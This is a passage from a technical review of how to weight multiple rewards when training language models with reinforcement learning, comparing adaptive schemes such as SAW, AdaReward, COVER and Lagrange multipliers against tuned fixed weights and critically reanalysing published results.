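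Adding a constant to the reward also changes the coefficient. In one task, the correctness reward runs from −3 to 3, so He and colleagues add 3 to avoid dividing by a mean near zero. If the mean and standard deviation are both 1.5, this lowers the coefficient from 1 to 0.33. They acknowledge this limitation, but say the shift did not change which reward had the higher coefficient in their experiments.

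They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to call software tools, with rewards for format and correctness. They also trained the smaller model to summarise Reddit posts, with rewards for quality and conciseness. The baselines were equal weights and the gradient rule from Lu and colleagues. Tool-calling scores below are percentages, and summary scores are out of 20.

| Task and model | Normalisation | Equal weights | Gradient rule | SAW |
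|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, 1.5B | summed | 32.55 | 33.41 | 33.53 |
| Tools, 1.5B | separate | 33.82 | 33.93 | 34.02 |
| Tools, 3B | summed | 36.27 | 35.60 | 36.35 |
| Tools, 3B | separate | 35.58 | 36.43 | 36.62 |
| Summaries, 1.5B | summed | 18.20 | 18.76 | 18.80 |
| Summaries, 1.5B | separate | 18.80 | 18.94 | 19.07 |

SAW has the highest score in every row, but its lead over equal weights in tool calling ranges from 0.08 to 1.04 points. Each figure averages four evaluations of the same trained model, so it doesn't reflect variation between training runs. Separate normalisation with equal weights gained 1.27 points on the smaller tool-calling model and lost 0.69 on the larger one. If that reversal is due to chance, most of SAW's gains are too small to trust.

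For the 1.5B model, equal weights with separate normalisation matched or beat SAW with summed rewards on both tasks. He et al. take this to mean that separate normalisation and SAW are two remedies for the same problem. The scale of the rewards could also explain much of the result. Correctness has a range of 6 and format a range of 1, so correctness probably dominates an equally weighted sum. In the equal-weight run, correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, and the model learned format quickly only after that. A larger constant weight on format might have shortened this delay.

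On summaries, SAW raised quality by 0.44 points and conciseness by 0.16 when the rewards were summed. Saturation can't explain these gains, because both rewards kept improving throughout training. The same language model scored the summaries in training and testing, so the results don't show whether another judge would prefer SAW's summaries.

Another rule, AdaReward, changes the weights according to how far a reward is from a target score. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it in *JudgePanel* to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write out a discussion between several imagined evaluators and then decide which of two responses is better. Four rewards covered the verdict, the quality of the discussion, its efficiency and its format.

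If $\rho_k$ is the target for reward $k$ and $\bar{R}_k$ its average in the batch, the rule computes

$$\delta_k = \rho_k - \bar{R}_k, \qquad \tilde{w}_k = w_k\,(1 + \alpha\,\delta_k), \qquad w_k \leftarrow 0.3\,w_k + 0.7\,\tilde{w}_k$$

where $\alpha$ is 0.5 below the target and 0.1 above it. The rule updates the weights every five steps and keeps $\tilde{w}_k$ within set limits.

Qian and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive weights under both kinds of normalisation. Each cell gives accuracy on RewardBench, then on RM-Bench, two tests of how well a model judges responses.

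| Normalisation | Fixed weights | AdaReward |
|---|---|---|
| Summed | 87.45 / 83.98 | 89.98 / 85.64 |
| Separate | 89.74 / 84.98 | 91.33 / 87.54 |

The adaptive rule added between 1.6 and 2.6 points in every comparison. These gains are larger than most of SAW's. Sampling error in the tests is fairly small because the benchmarks contain 2,985 and 3,981 examples. Separate normalisation with fixed weights scored within 0.24 points of AdaReward with summed rewards on RewardBench and within 0.66 on RM-Bench, but adding AdaReward to separate normalisation still improved the results.

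Qian and colleagues don't give the values of the fixed weights in this comparison or the variation between seeds. They list the adaptive run's starting weights as 5 for the verdict and 2 each for discussion quality and format, but the fixed-weight run may have used different ones.

The settings also suggest that AdaReward barely reduces the weight on a saturated reward. The format reward has a target of 0.99 and a maximum of 1, so it can exceed its target by only 0.01. At that maximum, each update lowers the weight by 0.07%, and halving it would take about 5,000 steps. The weight on a verdict reward that averages 0.1 below its target grows by 3.5% per update and doubles in about 100 steps.

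If the verdict and discussion rewards both stay below their targets, their weights end at their limits of 10 and 4 respectively, the same ratio as at the start. The main lasting change would be that format's weight relative to the others is roughly halved. A run with constant weights in those final proportions would show whether the gradual change mattered.

### Rules that use gradients or the frontier

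Lu and colleagues' gradient rule measures how each reward's gradient aligns with the sum of all the gradients:

$$I_i = \Big\langle \nabla J_i,\; \sum_k \nabla J_k \Big\rangle, \qquad w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\, e^{\eta I_i/\mu}}{\sum_k w_k\, e^{\eta I_k/\mu}}$$

Here $J_i$ is the expected value of reward $i$, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mu$ limits how far the weights move. A reward gains weight if its own gradient is large or if improving it also improves the others.

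Suppose the gradients for accuracy and clarity are both (1, 0), while the gradient for brevity is (−0.5, 1). The sum is (1.5, 1), so accuracy and clarity each score 1.5 and brevity scores 0.25. Brevity loses weight because it conflicts with the other two. GRAB, the correlation-based rule described earlier, would instead give more weight to a reward that conflicts with the others.

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on Math500, a set of 500 maths problems, with pass/fail rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They used three fixed weightings for the rewards in that order: (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), equal weights, and (0.25, 0.375, 0.375), which they call efficiency-focused. For each method, they averaged the scores of the checkpoints on the trade-off frontier.

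The gradient rule and the hypervolume rule had separate sets of fixed-weight baselines, with different training settings. The gradient experiments used a decaying learning rate, effectively no clipping (a limit on the size of each update) and no KL penalty in the reward. The table compares the gradient rule with the efficiency-focused fixed weighting from both sets. Each cell gives accuracy, average tokens and clarity.

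| Algorithm | Gradient rule | Fixed weights, gradient experiments | Fixed weights, hypervolume experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.6%, 650, 98.0% | 83.5%, 842, 95.0% | 83.7%, 650, 97.0% |
| REINFORCE | 80.2%, 1,202, 86.8% | 75.5%, 1,361, 82.5% | 77.8%, 676, 98.5% |
| RLOO | 82.0%, 701, 98.0% | 83.0%, 824, 94.0% | 83.0%, 565, 96.7% |

REINFORCE and RLOO are simpler policy-gradient algorithms that don't divide advantages by a group's standard deviation. The gradient rule looks strong against its own baselines, particularly on length, but most of that advantage disappears against the same fixed weights with the other training settings. The gradient rule and those fixed weights perform almost identically under GRPO. The gradient rule is 2.4 points more accurate under REINFORCE, but its answers are 78% longer and much less clear.

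In the gradient experiments with GRPO, the three fixed weightings gave average answer lengths between 831 and 861 tokens. Changing the training settings shortened answers by 130 to 192 tokens, depending on the weighting. The training settings therefore affected length more than the choice among these weights did, and a fair baseline would use the settings that suit fixed weights best.

During training, the gradient rule quickly lowered the weight on conciseness to about 0.2 and moved most of the difference to accuracy. All three baselines gave conciseness at least 0.25, so none of them tested that balance. The rule's step size shrinks over time, which makes the weights settle. As they settle, the rule turns into a fixed weighted sum, which Lu and colleagues argue can't reach the non-convex parts of the frontier.

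The gradient rule reached its frontier in 6.1 fewer steps than the baselines on average, or about 9% fewer. However, it needs separate gradients for each reward. When He and colleagues ran it with two rewards, each step took 2.6 to 2.9 times as long as an ordinary one, whereas SAW added less than 3% to the step time. Lu and colleagues reduce the computation by calculating the gradients only for the model's middle layers.

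The hypervolume rule multiplies the whole reward when a checkpoint extends the frontier. Across three algorithms and three weightings, it improved accuracy, length and clarity together in four of the nine comparisons and gave mixed results in the other five. On average, it took 0.2 more steps than fixed weights to reach its frontier.

Since group normalisation should largely cancel this factor, the GRPO results give a rough idea of how much training runs vary. With accuracy-focused weights, the run with the factor was 1.8 points more accurate and 82 tokens shorter. With efficiency-focused weights, it was 0.3 points more accurate and 81 tokens longer. If the KL penalty was part of the reward, the factor also changed the balance between the penalty and the rest of the reward, so some of these differences may not be due to chance. The result tables don't report variation across seeds.

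Lu and colleagues also report limited gains on Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where shortening the answers consistently lowered accuracy. They suggest that these models had too little capacity to improve both accuracy and brevity, or had little left to gain after pretraining. When two rewards truly conflict, changing the weights mostly moves the model along the frontier.

### When one reward falls while the sum rises

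A model can lose accuracy during training even if accuracy is one of the rewards. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, explain this with covariance. For a small policy update of size $\eta$, the average of reward $r_m$ changes by approximately

$$\eta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Cov}(r_m, s)\big]$$

where $s$ is the weighted sum of all the rewards and the covariance is across responses to one prompt. The change in $s$ itself depends on its covariance with itself, which is its variance and can't be negative. The sum therefore doesn't fall, but a single reward can.

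Suppose response A is correct but long and unclear, while B is wrong but short and clear. If each good quality earns 1 point, A scores 1 and B scores 2. Training makes B more likely, so the total reward rises and accuracy falls, because the two easier rewards add up to more than the harder one. A fixed weight above 2 on accuracy would make A score higher.

Lu and Jiang designed a rule called COVER to prevent this. It measures the covariance between each reward and the weight that each response carries in the model's update. Let $\bar{c}_m$ be a moving average of that covariance and $c_m^*$ a target. The reward's weight is $\lambda_m = e^{u_m}$, with

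$$u_m \leftarrow u_m + \eta_\lambda \max(0,\; c_m^* - \bar{c}_m)$$

The rule can raise a weight but never lower it directly, although raising one weight reduces the others' share of the total.

COVER was tested against nine existing methods, including equal weights, Lagrange multipliers and Lu and colleagues' gradient rule. With equal weights, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base's accuracy on MATH-500 rose to about 50% and then fell to 36%, while its answers became shorter and clearer. The same model trained on accuracy alone finished at 53.5%, so most of the fall came from the other rewards. On this model and an instruction-tuned version, every existing method that learned at all lost at least 10 points from its peak.

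The table shows how COVER's target for accuracy affected the result on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base. The figures are means and standard deviations over three seeds.

| Covariance target | Final accuracy | Drop from peak, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal fixed weights) | 35.8% ± 3.3 | 14.9 ± 3.2 |
| 0.15 | 35.1% ± 3.2 | 16.5 ± 5.3 |
| 0.20 | 38.9% ± 1.7 | 12.8 ± 1.7 |
| 0.30 | 38.3% ± 2.7 | 11.7 ± 4.1 |
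| 0.40 | 43.5% ± 4.2 | 10.1 ± 1.8 |

The highest target gained 7.7 points over equal weights, or about two and a half standard errors. This result is encouraging, but it is the best of four targets, and the test set has only 100 problems because MATH-500 was split three ways. The conciseness score also fell from 0.959 to 0.859, so the model ended at a different operating point.

The pattern across targets suggests that feedback contributed little. The measured covariance usually lay between 0.05 and 0.16, so with a target of 0.15 the rule responded to the measurements, but this gave no benefit. The covariance never reached targets of 0.20 or above, so the rule raised the accuracy weight at every step. At a target of 0.40, the shortfall would normally be between 0.24 and 0.35, so the logarithm of the weight would rise at a fairly steady rate, almost as it would under a preset exponential increase.

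By the end of that run, accuracy had 74% of the weight. Lu and Jiang compared this run with equal weights, but a constant accuracy weight between a third and 74% would have been a much closer match. Training on accuracy alone is the extreme case, and it ended 10 points above COVER. Another option is to keep an earlier checkpoint from the equal-weights run, where accuracy peaked at about 51%, although the answers may have been less clear and concise at that point.

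The covariance formula doesn't explain why test accuracy fell on MATH-500, since almost no training prompts had a negative covariance for accuracy. Lu and Jiang attribute the mismatch to the fact that the formula describes only one small step. The covariances were also measured on training prompts, so the model could have kept improving on those while getting worse on new ones. The formula fits better on IFEval, a test of instruction following, where helpfulness had a negative covariance on 42% of prompts and ended slightly lower.

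COVER worked best when a reward declined gradually. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, it reduced the drop in the pass rate from 14.1 to 9.0 points but made responses somewhat less concise. It did not prevent a collapse on XSum, a summarisation task, where summaries under equal weights shrank from 44 tokens to about four. On GSM8K, where equal weights already improved all the rewards, COVER ended 1.8 points lower than they did on accuracy and 4.8 points higher on conciseness.

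The choice of model and algorithm sometimes mattered as much as the weighting rule. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base with REINFORCE, accuracy fell 20 points from its peak with equal weights and four with COVER, which finished at 65%. With GRPO on the same model, equal weights caused no such fall, and both methods finished at 62%. Group normalisation may have helped, though the two algorithms also differ in other ways. But most GRPO runs on the Qwen2.5 models still lost accuracy.

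### Preset schedules as a baseline

None of the baselines in these four studies counts as tuned fixed weights, and none of the main comparisons includes a preset schedule. He and colleagues used only equal weights as their fixed baseline, and Qian and colleagues don't state theirs. Lu and colleagues tried three weightings that represent different priorities, but did not select one by a stated rule. Lu and Jiang tried unequal constant weights on IFEval and found that most of them raised one reward but lowered another.

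A two-stage schedule would be simple to add. In the tool-calling experiment, the developer could start with equal weights and shift most of the weight to format at step 30, when correctness levels off. For COVER, the schedule could increase the weight on accuracy at a steady exponential rate.

The right schedule is hard to know before training. In *JudgePanel*, format levelled off first, at around 50 steps, but in the tool-calling task correctness did. A developer who assumed that format is always the easier reward would have scheduled the second task in the wrong order. An adaptive rule can find the order within one run, whereas a preset schedule needs at least one pilot run to show when each reward levels off.

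## How much tuning does each approach need?

A fixed weighted sum has fewer settings than a Lagrange multiplier, but each weight has to be closer to its best value. With one extra component reward and a known target for its average, bisection finds a good fixed weight in about six runs, so a multiplier saves at most about five runs. The number of runs it could save grows quickly with the number of components. Developers can also choose fixed weights with less compute, for example by fitting them to ranked examples before training.

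### Counting the settings

With fixed weights, a developer can set the main reward's weight to 1 and tune one weight for each extra component. A Lagrange multiplier needs a threshold, a starting value, a step size and usually an upper bound. PID control replaces the step size with three gains. Constraints can share every setting except the threshold, and the lower figures in the last row assume that they do.

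| Extra components | Fixed weights | Plain multipliers | PID multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 to 12 | 8 to 18 |

The settings for reward weighting come on top of those for the training algorithm. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), training with PPO on human feedback often involves 12 or more interacting choices, including the KL coefficient, the reward scaling and the response length.

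Multipliers are easier to tune than the count makes them look. If a multiplier settles, its threshold determines where the model ends up, while the starting value and step size only affect how it gets there. In the earlier two-response example, multipliers that start at 0 and at 5 can both settle at the correct weight, whereas a fixed weight of 5 stays too high. The multiplier loses this advantage if the run ends before it settles.

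A constraint can also make another setting unnecessary. μ-PPO and ξ-PPO, for example, needed no KL target. But Moskovitz and colleagues list no starting value or separate step size for the multipliers, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to look for these in the code.

### When is a threshold easier to choose than a weight?

A threshold is easy to choose when it comes from a real requirement, such as a budget of 500 tokens per response. That number doesn't depend on the model or the scale of the other rewards, whereas the right weight on length depends on both.

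A threshold based on a real requirement may still need some adjustment. Several models described earlier missed their thresholds on new prompts, so a developer who needs a 500-token limit in use might have to train with a threshold of 450. Finding that number could take a few runs.

If no outside requirement sets the threshold, it has to be found by search. For Moskovitz and colleagues, that search took ten runs, as many as the search for fixed weights. Treating the two rewards separately also gave worse thresholds than looking for their joint peak.

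### Grids and bisection

A grid search with seven values per weight takes 7 runs for one weight, 49 for two and 343 for three. If the developer has a target for the average cost, bisection needs far fewer runs. It relies on the earlier result that raising the weight on a cost never raises the average cost of the best policy. The formula behind that result assumed a KL penalty and an unrestricted model, but the result also holds without those assumptions.

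Suppose policy 1 is best at weight $\lambda_1$ and policy 2 is best at a higher weight $\lambda_2$. Then

$$R_1 - \lambda_1 C_1 \ge R_2 - \lambda_1 C_2, \qquad R_2 - \lambda_2 C_2 \ge R_1 - \lambda_2 C_1$$

Adding the two inequalities gives

$$(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)(C_1 - C_2) \ge 0$$

so policy 2 can't have the higher cost. This argument doesn't need convexity. It works for any set of policies that a network can represent, as long as training finds the best one at each weight.

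The developer first trains at both ends of a range to check that the target lies between the two results. Each later run uses the midpoint of the remaining range and rules out half of it. In the two-response example, with a target cost of 0.2, the search goes as follows.

| Run | Weight | Average cost | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoints | 1 and 5 | 0.50 and 0.02 | 1 to 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.12 | 1 to 3 |
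| 2 | 2 | 0.27 | 2 to 3 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.18 | 2 to 2.5 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 0.22 | 2.25 to 2.5 |

The search takes six runs, whereas an even grid with a spacing of 0.25 would take 17. For a very wide range, halving on a logarithmic scale works better. For example, the seven fixed weights in *Safe RLHF* ran from 0.01 to 100. Testing both endpoints and then bisecting seven times would narrow that range until its ends differed by about 7%.

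Published sweeps suggest that response length often changes smoothly enough for this to work. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), which rescales rewards by length, responses grew steadily longer as the penalty coefficient fell. Task performance improved at first, then levelled off near the chosen coefficient of 0.33.

Bisection needs a target cost, which is the same number a Lagrangian method uses as its threshold. A developer who doesn't know that number has to search for it with either method, using a separate measure of quality.

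With several weights, changing one also shifts the quantities that the others control. Bisecting three weights in turn takes about 18 runs, and a second pass could double that. This is still far fewer than the 343 runs needed to try every combination of seven values per weight, but a multiplier method can adjust all three weights within a single run. Tuning the multiplier method by trying every combination of three step sizes and two starting values takes six runs.

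### Where noise breaks bisection

Two runs with the same weight can end at different costs. Suppose the final cost in the two-response example has a standard deviation of 0.03 between runs. The result would then fall on the wrong side of the target less than 1% of the time at a weight of 3, and about 28% of the time at a weight of 2.5.

A wrong result at 2.5 would permanently exclude the correct weight. The search would then probably end between 2.5 and 2.75, with an average cost of about 0.16 instead of 0.20. That error may be acceptable, but it limits how precise the search can be. Training four seeds at each weight would reduce the chance of a wrong result at 2.5 to about 12%, but would take four times the compute.

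In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe results after reinforcement learning as "often high variance" and average their evaluations over five checkpoints near the end of training. Averaging smooths fluctuations within a run but doesn't remove differences between runs.

A very small KL coefficient also makes the search longer, because the cost then changes sharply within a narrow range of weights, as in the earlier example with $\beta = 0.01$. Narrowing the range from 1–5 to a width of 0.004 takes ten runs in addition to the two at the endpoints.

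### Searching for thresholds during one run

Moskovitz and colleagues also tried to find both thresholds in one run. Their method, NM-PPO, uses the Nelder–Mead algorithm, which searches without gradients. It starts with three pairs of thresholds, trains the model towards each pair in turn and measures the quality of its text there. It then reflects the worst pair through the midpoint $\bar{\theta}$ of the other two:

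$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \bar{\theta} + (\bar{\theta} - \theta_{\text{worst}})$$

Suppose the two better pairs of intent and METEOR scores are (0.44, 0.18) and (0.46, 0.20), and the worst is (0.42, 0.20). Their midpoint is (0.45, 0.19), so the next pair to try is (0.48, 0.18). Depending on the result, the algorithm moves further in that direction or pulls back.

The NM-PPO run lasted 256,000 steps and took about 20 hours. Ten search runs and a final run, at 128,000 steps and 8 to 10 hours each, would take a total of 1.408 million steps and 88 to 110 hours. NM-PPO used about 18% as many steps, and Moskovitz and colleagues report that it still performed well.

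Moskovitz and colleagues started the search near the untrained model's scores, because otherwise it proposed target pairs that the model could not reach. They also limited each pair to an eighth of the run, since the model could otherwise spend most of its training on an impossible target.

They caution that the region of feasible thresholds was small, so one of the starting pairs may already have been fairly good. One run stopped at a local maximum, but others found the global one. The method also needs quality scores throughout training, which would be expensive if people had to provide them.

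It is unclear how much of the saving comes from using multipliers. Moskovitz and colleagues did not try the same single-run search on PPO's reward weights, where it might save as much.

### An upper bound that needed its own sweep

A multiplier's other settings can also require a search. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) studied simulated control tasks, not language, in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. Their policy is a trained transformer that adapts to a new task using the history of its own attempts. A multiplier makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely, and it changes after each attempt according to the cost incurred.

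To set the upper bound, they tested eight constant multipliers between 0.3 and 1,000 in each of five environments. In each one, they chose the largest value up to which the average reward stayed above 75% of its level without a multiplier. The resulting bounds ranged from 1 to 30, so a single bound would not have suited every environment. The step size needed less tuning, because they chose it from three candidates in one environment and then used the same multiple of the bound in every environment.

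This sweep required only an evaluation for each value because the multiplier acts on a policy that has already finished training. The same sweep would take eight training runs for a multiplier used during language model training. Eight runs would also be enough to compare eight fixed weights.

Kwon and colleagues chose fixed multipliers from the same sweep for comparison. The adaptive multiplier had a lower average cost than the fixed ones in four environments, but a higher cost and a higher reward in the fifth, where a simulated four-legged robot had to stay under a speed limit.

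In that environment, the adaptive multiplier increased the average cost compared with using no multiplier. Kwon and colleagues prove that a higher multiplier never raises the predicted cost of the next action if the history stays the same. But their model predicts costs only one step ahead, and different actions lead to a different history. Bisection could fail in such a case, because the total cost doesn't have to fall as the weight rises.

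### Fitting weights before training

The weights in Mu and colleagues' work at OpenAI would have been impossible to find with a grid. They used a language model to judge whether each response had certain features, such as a short apology or judgemental language. The total reward was

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from an ordinary reward model and $\phi_i$ is usually the probability that feature $i$ is present. There were 18 to 23 features, depending on whether the model should answer the request, refuse it or decline it with empathy. Trying seven values for each of 23 weights would take about $2.7 \times 10^{19}$ runs.

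Instead, they generated four responses to each prompt with a known order of quality. For a request that the model should refuse, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a response with forbidden content. They then chose the weights that minimised the average of

$$\max(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{worse}} - R_{\text{better}})$$

over pairs of responses. A pair adds nothing to this loss once the better response leads by at least 1 point, while a lead of 0.4 adds 0.6. Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category are enough. The weights then stay constant during reinforcement learning.

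Mu and colleagues compared the fitted weights with two sets chosen by hand. The F1 score below combines safety with willingness to answer harmless requests, and the margins are standard errors.

| Weights | F1 score | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 93.1% ± 0.9 | 2.9% |
| Set by hand, ten times larger | 92.9% ± 0.9 | 67.5% |
| Fitted | 94.1% ± 0.8 | 76.7% |

The F1 scores are too close to show a clear advantage for fitting the weights. Refusal style differed much more, mostly because the hand-set weights were made larger. Mu and colleagues also note that the hand-set weights could make the model safer but led it to refuse more harmless requests.

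Fitting the weights doesn't remove all the tuning. Mu and colleagues adjusted the grader's instructions by hand against 518 labelled responses. They also found that the ratio of prompts the model should refuse to prompts it should answer created a clear trade-off between safety and avoiding excessive refusals, so this ratio works much like another weight. A developer who has a threshold but no ranked responses could instead use the dual calculation described earlier.

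The paper by Mu and colleagues is limited evidence of what developers prefer. It describes a fixed weighted sum in a production-style chatbot pipeline, and OpenAI also used a fixed KL coefficient for InstructGPT. But two papers from one company, published in 2022 and 2024, don't establish an industry preference in 2026. Mu and colleagues also didn't test a multiplier, so their choice of fixed weights isn't evidence that a multiplier would have done worse.

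### Do weights carry over to larger models and longer runs?

If the best weights stayed the same as models grew, a developer could search a large grid of weights on a small model and reuse the best ones on a larger model. The most encouraging evidence comes from model merging, which combines several fine-tuned models by adding up their parameter changes, each scaled by a coefficient. *αTransfer* (Huang, Tam and colleagues, 2026) measured how similarly the same sets of coefficients ranked at different model sizes. The rank correlation with Qwen3-0.6B was 0.94 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.90 for Qwen3-4B. For pairs of vision models, it was between 0.58 and 0.84.

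Reward weights may carry over less well between models, because their effect depends on how the model already behaves. If a small model often broke the required format and a large one rarely did, group normalisation would give the same format weight a different influence on each. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that a length penalty had a much smaller effect on a 1.5-billion-parameter model than on a 7-billion-parameter one.

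*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) used the same weights at those two sizes: 0.9 for accuracy, 0.1 for format and then a length coefficient of 0.1. The length penalty shortened responses while preserving accuracy. However, the experiment compared that coefficient only with zero, so the best value could differ between sizes.

A weight on length may also fail to carry over to harder problems. *PACE* (2026) considers a reward of $1 - \alpha L$ for a correct answer of length $L$ and 0 for a wrong answer of almost no length. The correct answer scores higher only if

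$$\alpha < \frac{1}{L}$$

If length is measured in thousands of tokens, the coefficient $\alpha$ must be below 1 for a problem that needs 1,000 tokens and below 0.1 for one that needs 10,000. *PACE* concludes that no constant coefficient suits both easy and hard problems, and proposes a coefficient that varies with difficulty.

That conclusion goes too far if the developer values every token equally, because giving up on a problem that needs too many tokens is then the intended trade-off. A developer who doesn't want that trade-off could keep a constant coefficient but measure length relative to what is typical for similar prompts.

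Moskovitz and colleagues found that the best fixed weights also depend on training length. In *GOPO* (2026), which trains models on ranked rewards, Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters reached a given KL divergence in roughly half as many steps as the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Training all three for the same number of steps would therefore take the larger models further from their starting points. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) also finds that the best hyperparameters change with training length, although it studies pretraining and not reward weights.

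A multiplier could be most useful when the model size changes, because a 1% limit on harmful responses means the same thing at any size and the multiplier can find the new weight by itself. Not every threshold carries over, though. Girgis and colleagues required 95% accuracy from their largest maths model but only 75% from their smallest. A limited search found no study that tuned reward weights on a small model and then compared them with weights tuned directly on a larger one.

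### Averaging models trained on different rewards

Another option is to choose the balance after training. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train one model on each reward and then average their parameters:

$$\theta = \lambda\, \theta_1 + (1 - \lambda)\, \theta_2$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the parameters of the two trained models. Trying another $\lambda$ only requires generating and scoring new responses, so a developer with three rewards needs three training runs, however many combinations they try.

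Rame and colleagues tested this with LLaMA-7B on summaries of news articles and Reddit posts, using two reward models for each task. They compared the averaged models with models trained on fixed weighted sums, and measured the area between each trade-off frontier and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. The area was 0.367 for averaging and 0.340 for fixed weights on news, and 1.176 and 1.186 respectively on Reddit posts. Averaging therefore came close to the fixed-weight search on both tasks, though the search needs more compute.

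The method requires all the models to start from the same pretrained model and stay fairly close to it. Long runs without a KL penalty might move them too far apart. The rewards in these tests also overlapped, since each measured some aspect of a good summary. Correctness and brevity would be a harder pair, because a model trained only for brevity could learn to give empty answers.

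## Why do reported advantages shrink against strong fixed-weight baselines?

Adaptive weights look best when compared with untuned fixed weights, because part of the gap comes from the poor choice of fixed weights. Some language model studies include two fixed baselines, and the adaptive method's lead over the stronger one is often about half its lead over the weaker one, or less. The evidence from a fine sweep of fixed weights comes from simulated robots, where neither approach wins consistently. Applying that result to language models relies partly on analogy.

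### Twenty-five fixed multipliers on simulated robots

In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents on four simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. They tried 25 fixed multipliers per task, with ten seeds each, and plotted average reward and cost against the multiplier. They took the best fixed multiplier to be the one where the smoothed cost curve crosses the limit. This best multiplier differed widely between tasks, and rewards fell at higher multipliers.

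The plain dual update matched this point on two tasks and beat it on the other two, where the robot had to press buttons or push a box. It kept that advantage even against a fairly fine sweep of fixed weights. Spoor and colleagues attribute the gain to a very different learning path. Their multiplier started at 0.001, so the agent could begin learning the task with almost no penalty. A preset schedule that also starts low and rises later might have done as well.

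A 2026 revision of the study covers eight tasks with two cost limits each. The fixed multipliers now run from 0.1 to 10, each about 21% above the last. Spoor and colleagues also trained new agents at the chosen fixed value and compared them with agents trained using a plain multiplier and a PI-controlled one, for 2,480 runs in total. No method was consistently best, and the best method sometimes differed between the two cost limits of a single task.

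The table shows the four tasks in which a robot runs and incurs a cost for going too fast. Each entry gives the average reward, then the average cost. The adaptive columns list both multiplier rules.

| Robot | Limit of 25, fixed | Limit of 25, adaptive | Looser limit, fixed | Looser limit, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,292 at 6 | 1,683 at 25; 1,444 at 27 | 1,980 at 429 | 1,683 at 358; 1,713 at 347 |
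| Walker | 2,669 at 3 | 3,128 at 23; 3,132 at 30 | 4,334 at 410 | 3,400 at 382; 4,089 at 418 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,862 at 5 | 2,746 at 22; 2,965 at 17 | 4,089 at 284 | 2,940 at 315; 3,366 at 387 |
| Ant | −2,602 at 1 | 3,387 at 28; 3,332 at 19 | 4,023 at 506 | 2,727 at 323; 2,204 at 377 |

At the tight limit, both adaptive rules earned more reward than the fixed multiplier on three of the four robots. But the fixed runs used at most about a quarter of the allowed cost, even though Spoor and colleagues had chosen their multipliers to reach 25. The fixed multiplier also fell well short on a navigation task, where the cost was 4.75. The smoothed curve was evidently too imprecise for choosing multipliers where costs change steeply. Testing a few more multipliers near the chosen value would probably have raised both the cost and the reward, so the adaptive rules' clearest advantage here is that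 they came closer to the limit.

At the looser limit, the fixed multiplier had the highest average reward on all four robots and also the lowest cost on the half-cheetah. These reward leads are uncertain too, because results varied widely between seeds. If the spread that Spoor and colleagues report is a standard deviation, the fixed multiplier's lead of 723 over the better adaptive rule on the half-cheetah is barely larger than its standard error of about 680.

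In the ant results, some runs fell far short of the best available trade-off. Any agent that meets a tight limit also meets a looser one, so the best possible reward can't fall when the limit is relaxed. Yet agents trained with either adaptive rule earned less reward at the looser limit and incurred more than ten times the cost. How well training went can therefore affect results more than the choice of weighting rule.

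Even with a fixed multiplier, the weight on the raw cost in the revision changed throughout each run. Spoor and colleagues used the correction for reward scale from Stooke and colleagues, described earlier, which made the cost part of each update always $\lambda$ times as long as the reward part. With exact gradients, the two parts could cancel only at $\lambda = 1$, unless the reward gradient vanished. A multiplier fixed at 0.9 would keep pushing towards more reward, and one fixed at 1.1 would keep pushing towards less cost. Sampling noise makes this switch less sharp, but the correction may still help to explain why the fixed runs ended so far from their limits. A constant weight on the raw cost could have been a stronger baseline.

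PID control also had no consistent advantage over the plain multiplier, and *Saute RL* had earlier found no significant difference between the two. Spoor and colleagues tried only one set of gains, 0.0001 for both the proportional and integral terms. With that gain, a violation of 100 adds only 0.01 to the multiplier through the proportional term, which provides hardly any damping. But weak gains can't explain the result in *Saute RL*, where the proportional gain was a thousand times larger.

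Some of these lessons should carry over to language models. A fixed weight can miss its intended operating point there too, and training runs with the same settings can end differently. The robots learned from scratch over 1,750 rounds of data collection, whereas a language model already has most of its abilities when reinforcement learning begins, is often trained with a KL penalty, and may train for only a few hundred steps. A short run gives a multiplier less time to settle, but it could also make the order of learning more important. Even among robots, preliminary tests with a different algorithm, soft actor-critic, gave differently shaped trade-off curves.

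### Leads over weaker and stronger baselines

Five studies described earlier allow a rough test on language models. In each row of the table, the adaptive result stays the same and only the fixed baseline changes.

| Study and measure | Lead over the weaker baseline | Lead over the stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Girgis and colleagues, first-stage driving score | 0.284 (equal weights) | 0.151 (informed weights) |
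| *When Rewards Disagree*, accuracy | 3.2 points (equal weights) | 0.2 points (task counted double) |
| Pang and colleagues, accuracy on elusive questions | 6.4 points (coefficient of 0.5) | 2.9 points (better of 0.5 and 1) |
| Lu and colleagues, tokens saved under GRPO | 192 (original training settings) | 0 (other training settings) |
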